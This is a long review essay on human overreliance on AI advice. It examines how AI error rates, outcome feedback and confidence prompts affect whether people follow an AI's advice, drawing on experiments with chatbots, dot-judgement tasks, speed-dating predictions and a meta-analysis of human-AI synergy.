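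Participants who see the AI make an obvious mistake in one of every five cases learn that checking is worthwhile, whereas people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. An experiment in which the AI errs often could therefore find much less overreliance than the same people would show at work.

People's beliefs about machines fit this account, since they seem to become too pessimistic after a few visible failures and too optimistic after a long run without any. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often think imperfect automation is less reliable than it is. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid.

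Direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the error rate. In one described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. But even with the least reliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the job by hand. This suggests that frequent errors make people more careful, but still less careful than they would be alone.

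In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often a generative AI tool failed. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written request, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

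People who had seen the tool fail once offered 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. More errors therefore made people less willing to rely on the tool, but their offers fell by only 6 cents. If they had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, its value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. The drop in offers may have been smaller partly because participants had to write the request themselves and doubted that they would do it well, which would lower the tool's value to everyone.

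This experiment measured whether people wanted to use the AI. It did not test whether they would notice its mistakes, and someone who would pay less for a tool might still accept whatever it produces.

The kind of error matters too. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference in what people offered. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) did find that people respond to more than the number of errors. Their 611 participants played farmers predicting how much water two invented crops needed. They had a simple rule for one crop and had to work out the other from experience. For each crop, they could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI.

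When the AI made systematic errors on the difficult crop, people also used it less for the easy crop, even though its predictions there were still the best available. When it made errors on the easy crop, the effect could reverse, with people leaving more of the difficult predictions to it. There was also moderate evidence that, for the difficult crop, people preferred an AI that was always slightly off to one that was usually right but occasionally very wrong. Where researchers place errors in an experiment and how large they make them may therefore affect reliance, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

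The order of the AI's errors is another hidden choice. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more strongly to early mistakes. Vicente and Matute delayed the AI's first error for this reason, while Buçinca and colleagues placed it at the fourth question. Participants in these experiments had quite different first impressions of the AI, regardless of its overall accuracy.

It is hard to change an adviser's error rate without changing anything else. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a careful design in which an automated adviser was right on either 65% or 90% of trials, and three-quarters of the trials were identical in both conditions. Researchers can use those shared trials to compare how people treat the same advice from a better and a worse adviser. However, participants also read beforehand that the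 adviser was "only reasonably reliable" in one condition and "highly reliable" in the other. If they behaved differently, the cause could be either the errors they saw or the description they read.

The best strategy also changes with the AI's error rate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can be worse than no aid. That threshold can't apply to every task, because Cohen and colleagues' puzzle-solvers more than doubled their accuracy with an AI that was right only 60% of the time. They did so poorly alone that even a mediocre AI was worth following. If people follow a larger share of a more accurate AI's mistakes, some of that increase may be good judgement rather than bias.

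Users can also become more overreliant while making fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of every 100 cases and its users catch 70% of the errors, so six get through. If a new version is wrong on only one case in 100, the users might relax and catch just 30% of the errors. Their overreliance would rise from 30% to 70%, but fewer than one error per 100 cases would get through. The users would look far more biased with the new version, but they would still be much better off with it, unless the remaining errors were the most harmful ones.

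## Feedback after each decision

People can adjust to an AI's error rate only if they can find out when it was wrong. In an experiment, the simplest way is outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answer after each decision. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave this feedback after every noisy image and believe it helped people use the AI's advice well. If a lack of feedback causes much of the overreliance in other experiments, adding it should remove much of that overreliance.

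### What people can learn from feedback

People can learn from feedback how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are themselves, and which cases each tends to get wrong. These take different amounts of experience to learn, and not all of them protect people from overreliance.

An AI's overall accuracy is easy to learn if it is extreme. For example, an AI that gets four answers in a row wrong is probably a bad adviser. Smaller differences take longer to detect. An AI that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting four answers in a row right, while one that is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance. Someone who sees four right answers in a row should still have a lot of doubt about which of the two they are using.

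People who know that an AI is 80% accurate also need to know their own accuracy to decide whether to follow it. Someone who is right 70% of the time but thinks they are right 90% of the time will reject too much good advice. Feedback can correct that belief.

People who know only their own overall accuracy and the AI's can do no better than follow whichever is more accurate in every case. If that is the AI, they will repeat all of its mistakes. To avoid this, they have to learn where it fails, for example that it misreads photographs taken at night. This usually takes longer than learning how accurate it is overall, because a good AI makes few errors and people have to notice what those errors have in common. If the errors have nothing visible in common, people can't learn when to expect them. Feedback can therefore help people tell a good AI from a bad one but leave them just as likely to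 follow the good one when it is wrong.

### A chatbot that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

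Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

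In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the student's original answer in every group. If students had learned from the first four, those whose assistant had always been wrong should have resisted it. They did resist it more, but 61% still switched to its answer, compared with 80% of students whose assistant had been right half the time and 95% of those whose assistant had always been right.

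The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. This time the assistant's record made no difference. The assistant persuaded 89% of students when it had always been wrong and 90% when it had always been right.

#### How the final question affects the rates

These rates are very high partly because of the final question. Jones and colleagues picked one that the student had been least sure about, and average confidence in the original answer was only 21% in the first experiment. Many students might have changed such an answer without any advice. The researchers estimated how often this would happen:

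Chance of switching without persuasion = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

By this formula, people who are completely unsure would switch half the time, and people who are certain would never switch. The average in the first experiment was 40%. The baseline for the 61% who followed the consistently wrong assistant should therefore be 40%, not zero.

The choice of question also explains why students seemed to forget what they had learned. The first four conversations were about answers they had been very confident in. When the consistently wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% on the final question, probably because students were less confident in their original answer.

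The assistant's final answer was correct for about half of the students in these two experiments, so switching was often the right decision. The rates therefore measure how much people relied on the assistant, not how much they overrelied on it.

#### Randomising the feedback

Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in ways other than feedback. They fixed this in the third experiment by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also chose a final question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so this time every switch was overreliance. The formula predicts that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

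About half of the students had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw a single message stating its answer. The table shows the results for conversations in all three experiments.

| Share who switched to the assistant's answer on the final question | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, assistant always right before | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure, assistant right half of the time before | 80% | 88% |
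| Student unsure, assistant always wrong before | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, assistant always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and correct, assistant always wrong before | 21% | 48% |

Feedback reduced overreliance on the consistently wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. That was not significantly above the rate expected by chance, though it was close to the threshold for significance. This supports the view that people can avoid overreliance if the experiment gives them the information they need.

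However, when the consistently right assistant finally gave a wrong answer, 67% of students with feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those without. Feedback changed which assistant students followed, but it did not reduce their overreliance overall. Averaged across the two assistants, about 44% of students followed the wrong advice with or without feedback.

The students who followed the consistently right assistant were not necessarily biased. They had just learned that it was right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. With that record, switching was reasonable, even though it turned out badly. Following an assistant that has been wrong every time is harder to defend, because on a question with two possible answers, its disagreement is a good sign that your own answer is right.

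The single messages were less persuasive than conversations, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% of students followed a message from the consistently right source and 6% followed one from the consistently wrong source. Without it, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students therefore didn't need a conversation to learn how much to trust the assistant, and may simply have learned how often its answers were right.

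#### Noticing errors without learning from them

Students without feedback still noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an assistant that was always right persuaded 83% of the students it disagreed with, compared with 53% for one that was always wrong. Students also said afterwards that the assistant that was always right had made fewer mistakes. But both assistants were equally persuasive on the final question.

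Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, feedback confirms errors people already suspect as well as revealing ones they have missed. They may need that confirmation before they change their opinion of the AI.

Even with feedback, people may follow an assistant they consider unreliable. In the first experiment, students who received feedback rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, but most still followed it on the final question.

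#### Trust before any experience

Supporters of the general view can point out that people readily followed the assistant before they knew anything about it. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. All the decision-makers received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with the decision-maker in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

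After four correct answers, the AI's success rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase. After two correct and two wrong answers, it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. Another of their analyses did find an increase in trust, from 74% to 90%, comparing groups in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for the truth.

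People may have followed the AI more than the human advisers because its arguments were better, rather than because they favour machines. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to argue about subjects they didn't understand.

The experiments also differ from most uses of AI. The model's task was to persuade people of whatever answer it had been assigned, and real assistants are rarely wrong every time. The students in the first three experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to challenge the model. With only four earlier conversations, they also had little chance to learn which kinds of question it got wrong. Participants in the noisy-image study saw the correct answer after each of 192 images with AI advice, so they could learn much more about the AI's errors.

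### Learning without feedback

Other researchers have found that people can learn how good an adviser is without seeing the correct answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) showed 46 people two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which contained more. Participants answered, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers and then answered again. The advisers had human faces and recorded voices. Two were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%.

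Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and everyone saw their own overall score after each block of 50 trials. The more accurate advisers had more influence on both groups, and the tone made no significant difference. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the group without the tone, the advisers' accuracy clearly affected how far participants changed their answers, but its effect on their ratings of trust fell just short of significance.

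People can learn without feedback because a good adviser agrees with them more often, as long as they are fairly good at the task themselves. If the person's judgements and the adviser's are independent, then on a question with two possible answers:

Probability of agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *a* is the person's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. A participant with that accuracy should agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of trials and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The difference is small, but participants heard from each adviser about 100 times. They could also learn more from the trials where they were confident, since an adviser who disagrees with a confident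 answer is more likely to be wrong.

The formula also helps explain why students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned so little without feedback. If *a* is 50%, the probability of agreement is 50% however accurate the adviser is. For the first four conversations, the researchers had chosen two questions that each student got right and two that they got wrong. A consistently right assistant agreed with the student's two correct answers, and a consistently wrong one agreed with the two incorrect answers, so both agreed twice. Students couldn't use their confidence to judge the assistant either, because they had been very sure of all four answers.

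Jones and colleagues arranged the questions this way to balance agreement between the groups, but doing so removed a clue that people often have outside the laboratory. Their results show that people may fail to notice a bad adviser when agreement is uninformative, but not that people always need feedback.

#### Trusting advisers who share your mistakes

Agreement is a poor substitute for feedback when people and their advisers make the same errors. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in a second experiment with another 46 people. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, largely because it repeated most of the participant's mistakes.

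Without feedback, people's ratings of trust depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often it was right. Their decisions depended on agreement too, but the adviser's accuracy also had some influence. With feedback, accuracy strongly affected trust, but people still trusted advisers who agreed with them somewhat more.

People seem to judge AI in a similar way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked crowd workers to predict whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the other person again. In the first 20 cases, which people in a pilot study had felt confident about, a machine learning model gave the same answer as most of those people 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Participants never learned whether the model was right.

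How much the model had agreed with participants earlier significantly affected how often they followed it on ten more cases. In a second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended mainly on that figure, and the model's earlier agreement with them no longer mattered much.

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy once can therefore partly replace feedback after each case. It can stop people from trusting an AI just because it agrees with them, but it doesn't show them which cases the AI gets wrong. Lu and Yin also warn that people who focus on the overall figure may ignore what they could learn from when the AI agrees or disagrees with them.

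#### Advice that looks wrong

People can judge the quality of some advice from the advice itself. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people quickly form opinions of advisers. Participants estimated the dates of historical events, and the advice consisted of a date and a range of years. Jones and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can learn about advisers without feedback.

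Someone who doesn't know exactly when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is a terrible guess and 1778 is a reasonable one. They can also tell that an adviser who gives a range of several centuries doesn't know. When a question has only two possible answers, people have much less to judge the advice by, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the adviser was nearly right or had no idea. A chatbot can also make a poor answer seem plausible by explaining it well.

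Without feedback, people's ability to detect a bad AI depends on the kind of advice it gives and on how often they are right themselves. Unfamiliar questions with two possible answers remove most of the clues, so researchers who use them are likely to find more overreliance than researchers whose participants can recognise a ridiculous answer.

### When feedback increases trust more than accuracy

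In two experiments with 1,511 people, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found a much weaker connection between greater reliance on a good AI and better decisions than one would expect if feedback always helped people use advice well.

Participants read about 12 couples who had met through speed dating, the first two for practice, and estimated the chance that each couple would go on a second date. They then went through the couples again with an AI's estimates and could revise their own. The AI was about 79% accurate on cases it hadn't seen in training and was generally better than the participants. Half of the conditions included feedback after each revised estimate. The researchers also varied whether participants saw an explanation of the AI's estimates. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

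Feedback modestly but clearly increased the weight of advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved by about half as much in the first experiment. In the second, it improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Without feedback, people moved beyond the AI's estimate in 8% of cases, for example by changing a 40% estimate to 80% after the AI suggested 60%. With feedback, they did so in 21% of cases. Feedback also made them move away from the AI's estimate more often, in 7% of cases compared with 3% without it.

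Ahn and colleagues describe moving beyond the AI's estimate as overtrust, but participants may have learned to exaggerate from the feedback. It showed only whether a couple had a second date, not how likely one had been. Whenever a couple did have one, an estimate of 100% would have looked better than 70%. The researchers' main measure, the average distance between the estimate and the outcome, also favors exaggeration. For a couple with a 70% chance, an estimate of 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while an estimate of 100% will be off by only 30. Moderate overshooting was associated with smaller errors by this measure, and only larger overshooting was harmful. But the bonus depended on the squared error, which an estimate of 70% would have minimized on average.

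Participants with feedback also reacted strongly to individual mistakes. After following the AI when their own estimate would have been better, they relied on it less for the next couple of decisions and tended to make larger errors. One mistake is weak evidence about an AI that is right about four times out of five, so they were probably learning from noise. Participants without feedback showed no clear reaction of this kind, since they couldn't know that the advice had hurt them.

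Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar aversion to algorithms in 2015 among people who had seen one make mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger likewise suggest that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Feedback can therefore cause underreliance by making an AI's mistakes more noticeable.

But Ahn and colleagues' participants still relied on the AI more when they had feedback. They saw its successes as well as its mistakes and could decide for each couple how far to follow it, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make a single choice. People who overreact to an AI's mistake can recover if they keep seeing its advice, but they can't learn much more about the AI once they give up on it.

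These results make it risky to judge feedback only by how much it reduces overreliance. After an AI makes a mistake, people may become more suspicious of everything it recommends and reject more of its correct recommendations as well as its wrong ones.

### When the answer comes late or never

Most experiments that provide feedback do so within seconds. In many jobs, people wait months for the outcome, and by then they may not remember why they made the decision or what the AI recommended. The outcome may also depend on more than the decision. If a company hires someone on an AI's recommendation and the new employee leaves after a year, the AI may have misjudged them, or they may have had a bad manager.

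Some outcomes never become known. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and never learns how well they would have done. Similarly, a bank that follows an AI's mistaken advice to lend will eventually see the borrower default, but if it follows mistaken advice to refuse a loan, it won't find out that the borrower would have repaid. However long the bank's staff use the AI, they could learn to distrust its approvals while still following its mistaken refusals.

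*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied what people learn when an outcome follows a series of decisions. In its naval battle game, 26 people commanded five aircraft with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw a final score when the game ended. Each person played six games.

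Both advisers gave imperfect recommendations. Players generally scored better when they waited to launch defensive aircraft and sent them out gradually, but the defence adviser recommended launching several immediately. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their plan, and in effect the wrong adviser.

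If people do this at work, delayed feedback could make them reject good advice from one system while continuing to follow bad advice from another. But the game provides only weak evidence that the delay was responsible. No group received immediate feedback, and players could see a running score throughout each game. The difficulty also changed between games, so a player might have done badly because the game was harder. Some players did change their defence, and those who had launched defensive aircraft early and all at once were particularly likely to do so after a bad result.

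Having two advisers may also have caused some of the confusion. To separate this from the effect of delayed feedback, researchers would need to assign people to one adviser or two, and within each group give only some people feedback after each decision.

### Comparing studies with and without feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies, so it covers more tasks than individual experiments do. It compares the performance of people working with AI against that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made the combination better overall than the better of the two alone.

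Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and argue that most of them gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 studies, including the noisy-image research, gave feedback during the main task. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate review in which only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decisions gave outcome feedback.

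All 370 results in the meta-analysis came from artificial settings in which people had only one task. They therefore can't show whether feedback would help people who are busy with other work, which is when supporters of the general view expect the most automation bias.

#### What the average effects mean

Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which allows researchers to compare results from tasks with different scoring systems:

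*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

The full calculation also includes a small correction for sample size. A positive value means synergy.

The average effect size was −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. If the better of the human and the AI scores 70% alone on a task with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the two together would score about 68% without feedback and 71% with it. Even if feedback caused the whole difference, it would add about three percentage points on this task.

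The estimates are also uncertain. Berger and colleagues report 95% credible intervals of −0.37 to 0.00 without feedback and −0.28 to 0.34 with it. Each interval contains the true average with 95% probability if their statistical model is right, so the true average in studies with feedback could be negative. If the probability that feedback was related to synergy had been 50% before the data, it would be about 70% after. Berger and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

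Something other than feedback may also explain the difference. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback could have had easier tasks or more suitable AI systems. Berger and colleagues checked each study characteristic considered in the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But they couldn't check characteristics that nobody had recorded, and with only ten studies in the feedback group, a few unusual ones could have a large effect. The noisy-image research is one of the ten, and its good results contribute to their average, so the meta-analysis is not completely independent evidence that feedback was what helped people in that experiment.

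The comparison could also underestimate the benefits of feedback. Most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. Berger and colleagues could examine individual trials in three studies, and found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had useful information about it.

Synergy also doesn't rule out overreliance. The meta-analysis provides some evidence that people who get feedback use AI better, but it can't show that they repeat fewer of the AI's mistakes.

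#### Feedback and explanations

The difference was larger in studies that explained the AI's advice. With explanations but no feedback, average synergy was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). Studies without explanations provided no good evidence that feedback mattered.

Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. Someone may find an applicant's job history a convincing reason for an AI to reject a loan, but only the outcomes of many loans can show whether it is a good one. Without feedback, a plausible explanation might just make people more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

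Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations and found no sign that they worked better together, either for trust or for accuracy. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause and effect than a comparison between different studies. But the study used only one task, predicting whether two people would go on a second date, with ten scored cases per person. The explanations were bar charts of the factors behind the AI's estimates. Second dates are hard to predict, so even a good explanation may have given participants little help in spotting the AI's mistakes. Feedback might make explanations more useful in a task where people can check the reasoning and have time to learn which arguments tend to be wrong.

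## Asking people how confident they are

A confidence prompt is easier to use at work than feedback, because an organisation can ask staff how sure they are of a decision even if nobody will ever learn the right answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggested that their prompt might have helped people in the noisy-image study use the AI's advice well.

Their suggestion assumes that people evaluate a decision in order to rate it, that evaluating it makes them deliberate, and that deliberating makes them less likely to follow wrong advice.

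### Where the reasoning could fail

People can rate their confidence without examining their decision. Double and Birney's (2019) review of how such ratings affect people, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, distinguishes between cues from working on a problem, such as how quickly the answer came, and beliefs people already hold about themselves. Someone who presses "high" because they think they are good at puzzles hasn't evaluated their answer to the current one. In one experiment described in the review, people who rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task judged their overall performance less accurately afterwards than people who gave no ratings.

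Rating confidence in a decision after making it can't improve that decision unless people can still change it. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, point out that such a rating can affect accuracy only through the ratings people gave earlier, or because they expect to give another. Doubt doesn't always lead people to check an AI's responses. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves or in the AI did not predict how much they checked.

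The link between deliberation and overreliance is also uncertain. Thinking hard about a blurred photograph may lead one person to recognise a bear and reject the AI's answer of "dog", and another to realise that they can't make out the animal and so accept the AI's answer.

### Ratings during reasoning tests

Psychologists have compared people who rate their confidence with people who don't, mostly on tasks without AI. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) used 12 puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Participants predicted their score before they began.

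The first experiment had 102 participants in three groups. After each puzzle, one group rated how confident they were in their answer. A second group rated how confident they were that two coloured squares were identical, so they saw the word "confident" but did not have to evaluate their puzzle answer. The control group rated how closely the squares matched in colour.

The three groups had similar average scores, but participants who had predicted a high score tended to do better if their rating included the word "confident", even when the rating was about the squares. Double and Birney conclude that the word reminded people of their existing self-confidence, and that reflecting on the puzzles had little to do with the difference.

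In the second experiment, with 121 participants, one group rated how "likely" it was that they had answered correctly. This time the effect appeared mainly among people who had predicted a low score, who did worse when asked how "confident" they were than when they rated the squares. The "likely" question had no significant effect, but the results for the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, so there is only weak evidence that changing one word solves the problem. Double and Birney also excluded everyone who solved two or fewer puzzles, 23 people in the first experiment and 41 in the second. If the ratings affected how many people did that badly, excluding them could have distorted the comparison.

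An earlier experiment with older adults in their review fits the same pattern. Rating their confidence improved the scores of people with high self-confidence and lowered the scores of people with little, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning ability. If confidence ratings have similar effects on people using AI advice, they could help those who already trust their own judgement and harm those who doubt it, who may be the most likely to defer to a machine. A study could then find an average effect of zero even though the ratings helped some people and harmed others.

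### Ratings during visual tasks

Experiments on visual judgements are more relevant to the noisy-image study. In *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (2023), Li, Hu and colleagues ran two experiments with 28 people each.

Participants judged which of two colours covered more of a rectangle, or which of two circles contained more dots. Each person judged 400 pictures. After choosing, they rated their confidence for half of the pictures and pressed a number the computer had picked for the other half, so both conditions required an extra key press.

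People were slower and slightly more accurate when they had to rate their confidence. Their typical response time rose from 1.52 to 1.74 seconds for the colours and from 0.94 to 1.06 seconds for the dots.

To find out why, Li and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence for one answer over the other. A person answers when the tally reaches a threshold. The model estimates separately how quickly evidence builds up and how much the person requires. Asking for confidence ratings raised the threshold but had no detectable effect on how quickly evidence built up, so people seem to have waited for more evidence before answering. This is good support for the idea that a confidence prompt makes people deliberate.

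Double and Birney's 2024 experiments had less encouraging results. Students saw two squares of dots for 0.16 seconds and chose the one with more. In some blocks they had two buttons, "left" and "right". In others they had four, from "definitely left" to "definitely right", so they had to choose a side and judge their confidence in a single click. The four buttons made them slower and less accurate. Asking about confidence separately, after the choice, did not significantly affect speed or accuracy.

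| Experiment | People analysed or recruited | When they rated confidence | Accuracy with rating | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, colours | 28 | After choosing | 82% | 79% |
| Li and colleagues, dots | 28 | After choosing | 87% | 85% |
| Double and Birney, dots, experiment 1 | 40 | In the same click | 75% | 78% |
| Double and Birney, dots, experiment 2 | 40 | In the same click | 71% | 79% |
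| Double and Birney, dots, experiment 2 | 40 | After choosing | 80% | 79% |
| Double and Birney, dots, experiment 3 | 80 | In the same click | 73% | 77% |
| Double and Birney, puzzles, experiment 1 | 68 | After choosing | 59% | 57% |
| Double and Birney, puzzles, experiment 2 | 79 | After choosing | 50% | 53% |

In the third dot experiment, half the students had to wait 4.5 seconds before the buttons appeared, which gave them time to decide first. The four buttons did not reduce these students' accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from judging confidence while still deciding, rather than from having more buttons.

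Rating confidence after the choice helped in Li and colleagues' experiments but not in Double and Birney's, possibly because Li and colleagues left each picture on screen until the person answered, so a more cautious person could gather more evidence. Double and Birney's dots had vanished by the time people answered. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Li and colleagues paid a small bonus for each correct answer, while Double and Birney's students took part for course credit.

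Both teams may also have underestimated the effect of ratings, because the same people worked both with and without ratings. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonder and Gopher in which people who had rated their confidence remained more accurate on a later task without ratings. If caution carries over, it would also improve the results in the blocks without ratings.

The confidence buttons in the noisy-image study are more like a rating given after the choice than one combined with it, so the dot experiments give little reason to think the buttons harmed accuracy. They may have improved it by a few percentage points, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. But none of these visual tasks included advice, and a person who takes longer over a picture may still accept a wrong answer shown beside it.

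### Doubt can make people follow the AI

Li and colleagues think that asking people to rate their confidence makes them cautious by making them feel less certain. When an AI is available, that uncertainty could lead people to accept its answer.

Cohen and colleagues examined 206 cases in which people working on visual puzzles first chose a different answer from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels, compared with 36% at the highest. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but other experiments have found the same tendency.

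*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 121 people used short company summaries to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Participants gave their own prediction on a slider from −100 to 100, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers treated the first answer's distance from zero as a measure of confidence.

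| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| AI was wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Unsure people switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Their doubt made them rely on the AI more, but it did not help them choose when to do so.

Takayanagi and colleagues propose "self-confidence shaping", raising or lowering people's confidence so that they rely on an AI appropriately. They estimate that it could improve performance by nearly 50%, but this is a projection from the table, not the result of an intervention. They assume that confident people whose confidence fell would accept correct advice 41.2% of the time instead of 27.9%, a relative increase of about 48%. This figure measures how often people switch, not how often they are right. People may also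 have been more confident about easier cases, in which case lowering their confidence would not make them behave like the less confident group.

The intervention would also have to lower people's confidence when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong. Lowering everyone's confidence would add about 13 correct switches for every 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, but about 22 mistaken ones for every 100 in which it was wrong. To get only the benefits, a system would need to detect when the AI was wrong, and then it could correct the advice instead.

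The tone of the summaries may influence confidence. The researchers randomly varied the tone while keeping the facts the same, and people were more confident after reading positive or negative versions than neutral ones. The researchers did not test whether changing the tone would improve decisions.

### A rating is milder than a forced first answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Confidence prompts make different demands on people, so they may not have the same effect, although this result is sometimes used as a reason to expect it. When cognitive forcing makes people answer before they see the advice, they can compare the two and easily notice any disagreement. With a confidence prompt, people who see the advice immediately can still copy it and report high confidence.

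*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people can rate their confidence without thinking as hard as they could. In an experiment without AI, 241 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. The control group did nothing else. A second group first had to say which details favoured the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. A third could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and a fourth had completed training with feedback on their accuracy and confidence.

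All three groups with an extra intervention were more accurate than the control group, which only rated its confidence. Considering the opposite answer also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but they found it more demanding. Ma and colleagues note a similar drawback in earlier cognitive forcing designs, which made people think more carefully but gave them a worse experience.

### Teaching people to judge their own confidence

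A rating might be more useful if people's confidence were a better guide to whether they were right. Ma and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence, and gets six right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 15 points.

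In an experiment by Ma and colleagues with 94 people who had an AI's help, larger calibration errors correlated moderately with more overreliance and more underreliance (0.34 and 0.40). These correlations don't show that poor calibration caused the mistakes, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as overreliance. People who were bad at the task could have had both larger calibration errors and more wrong answers.

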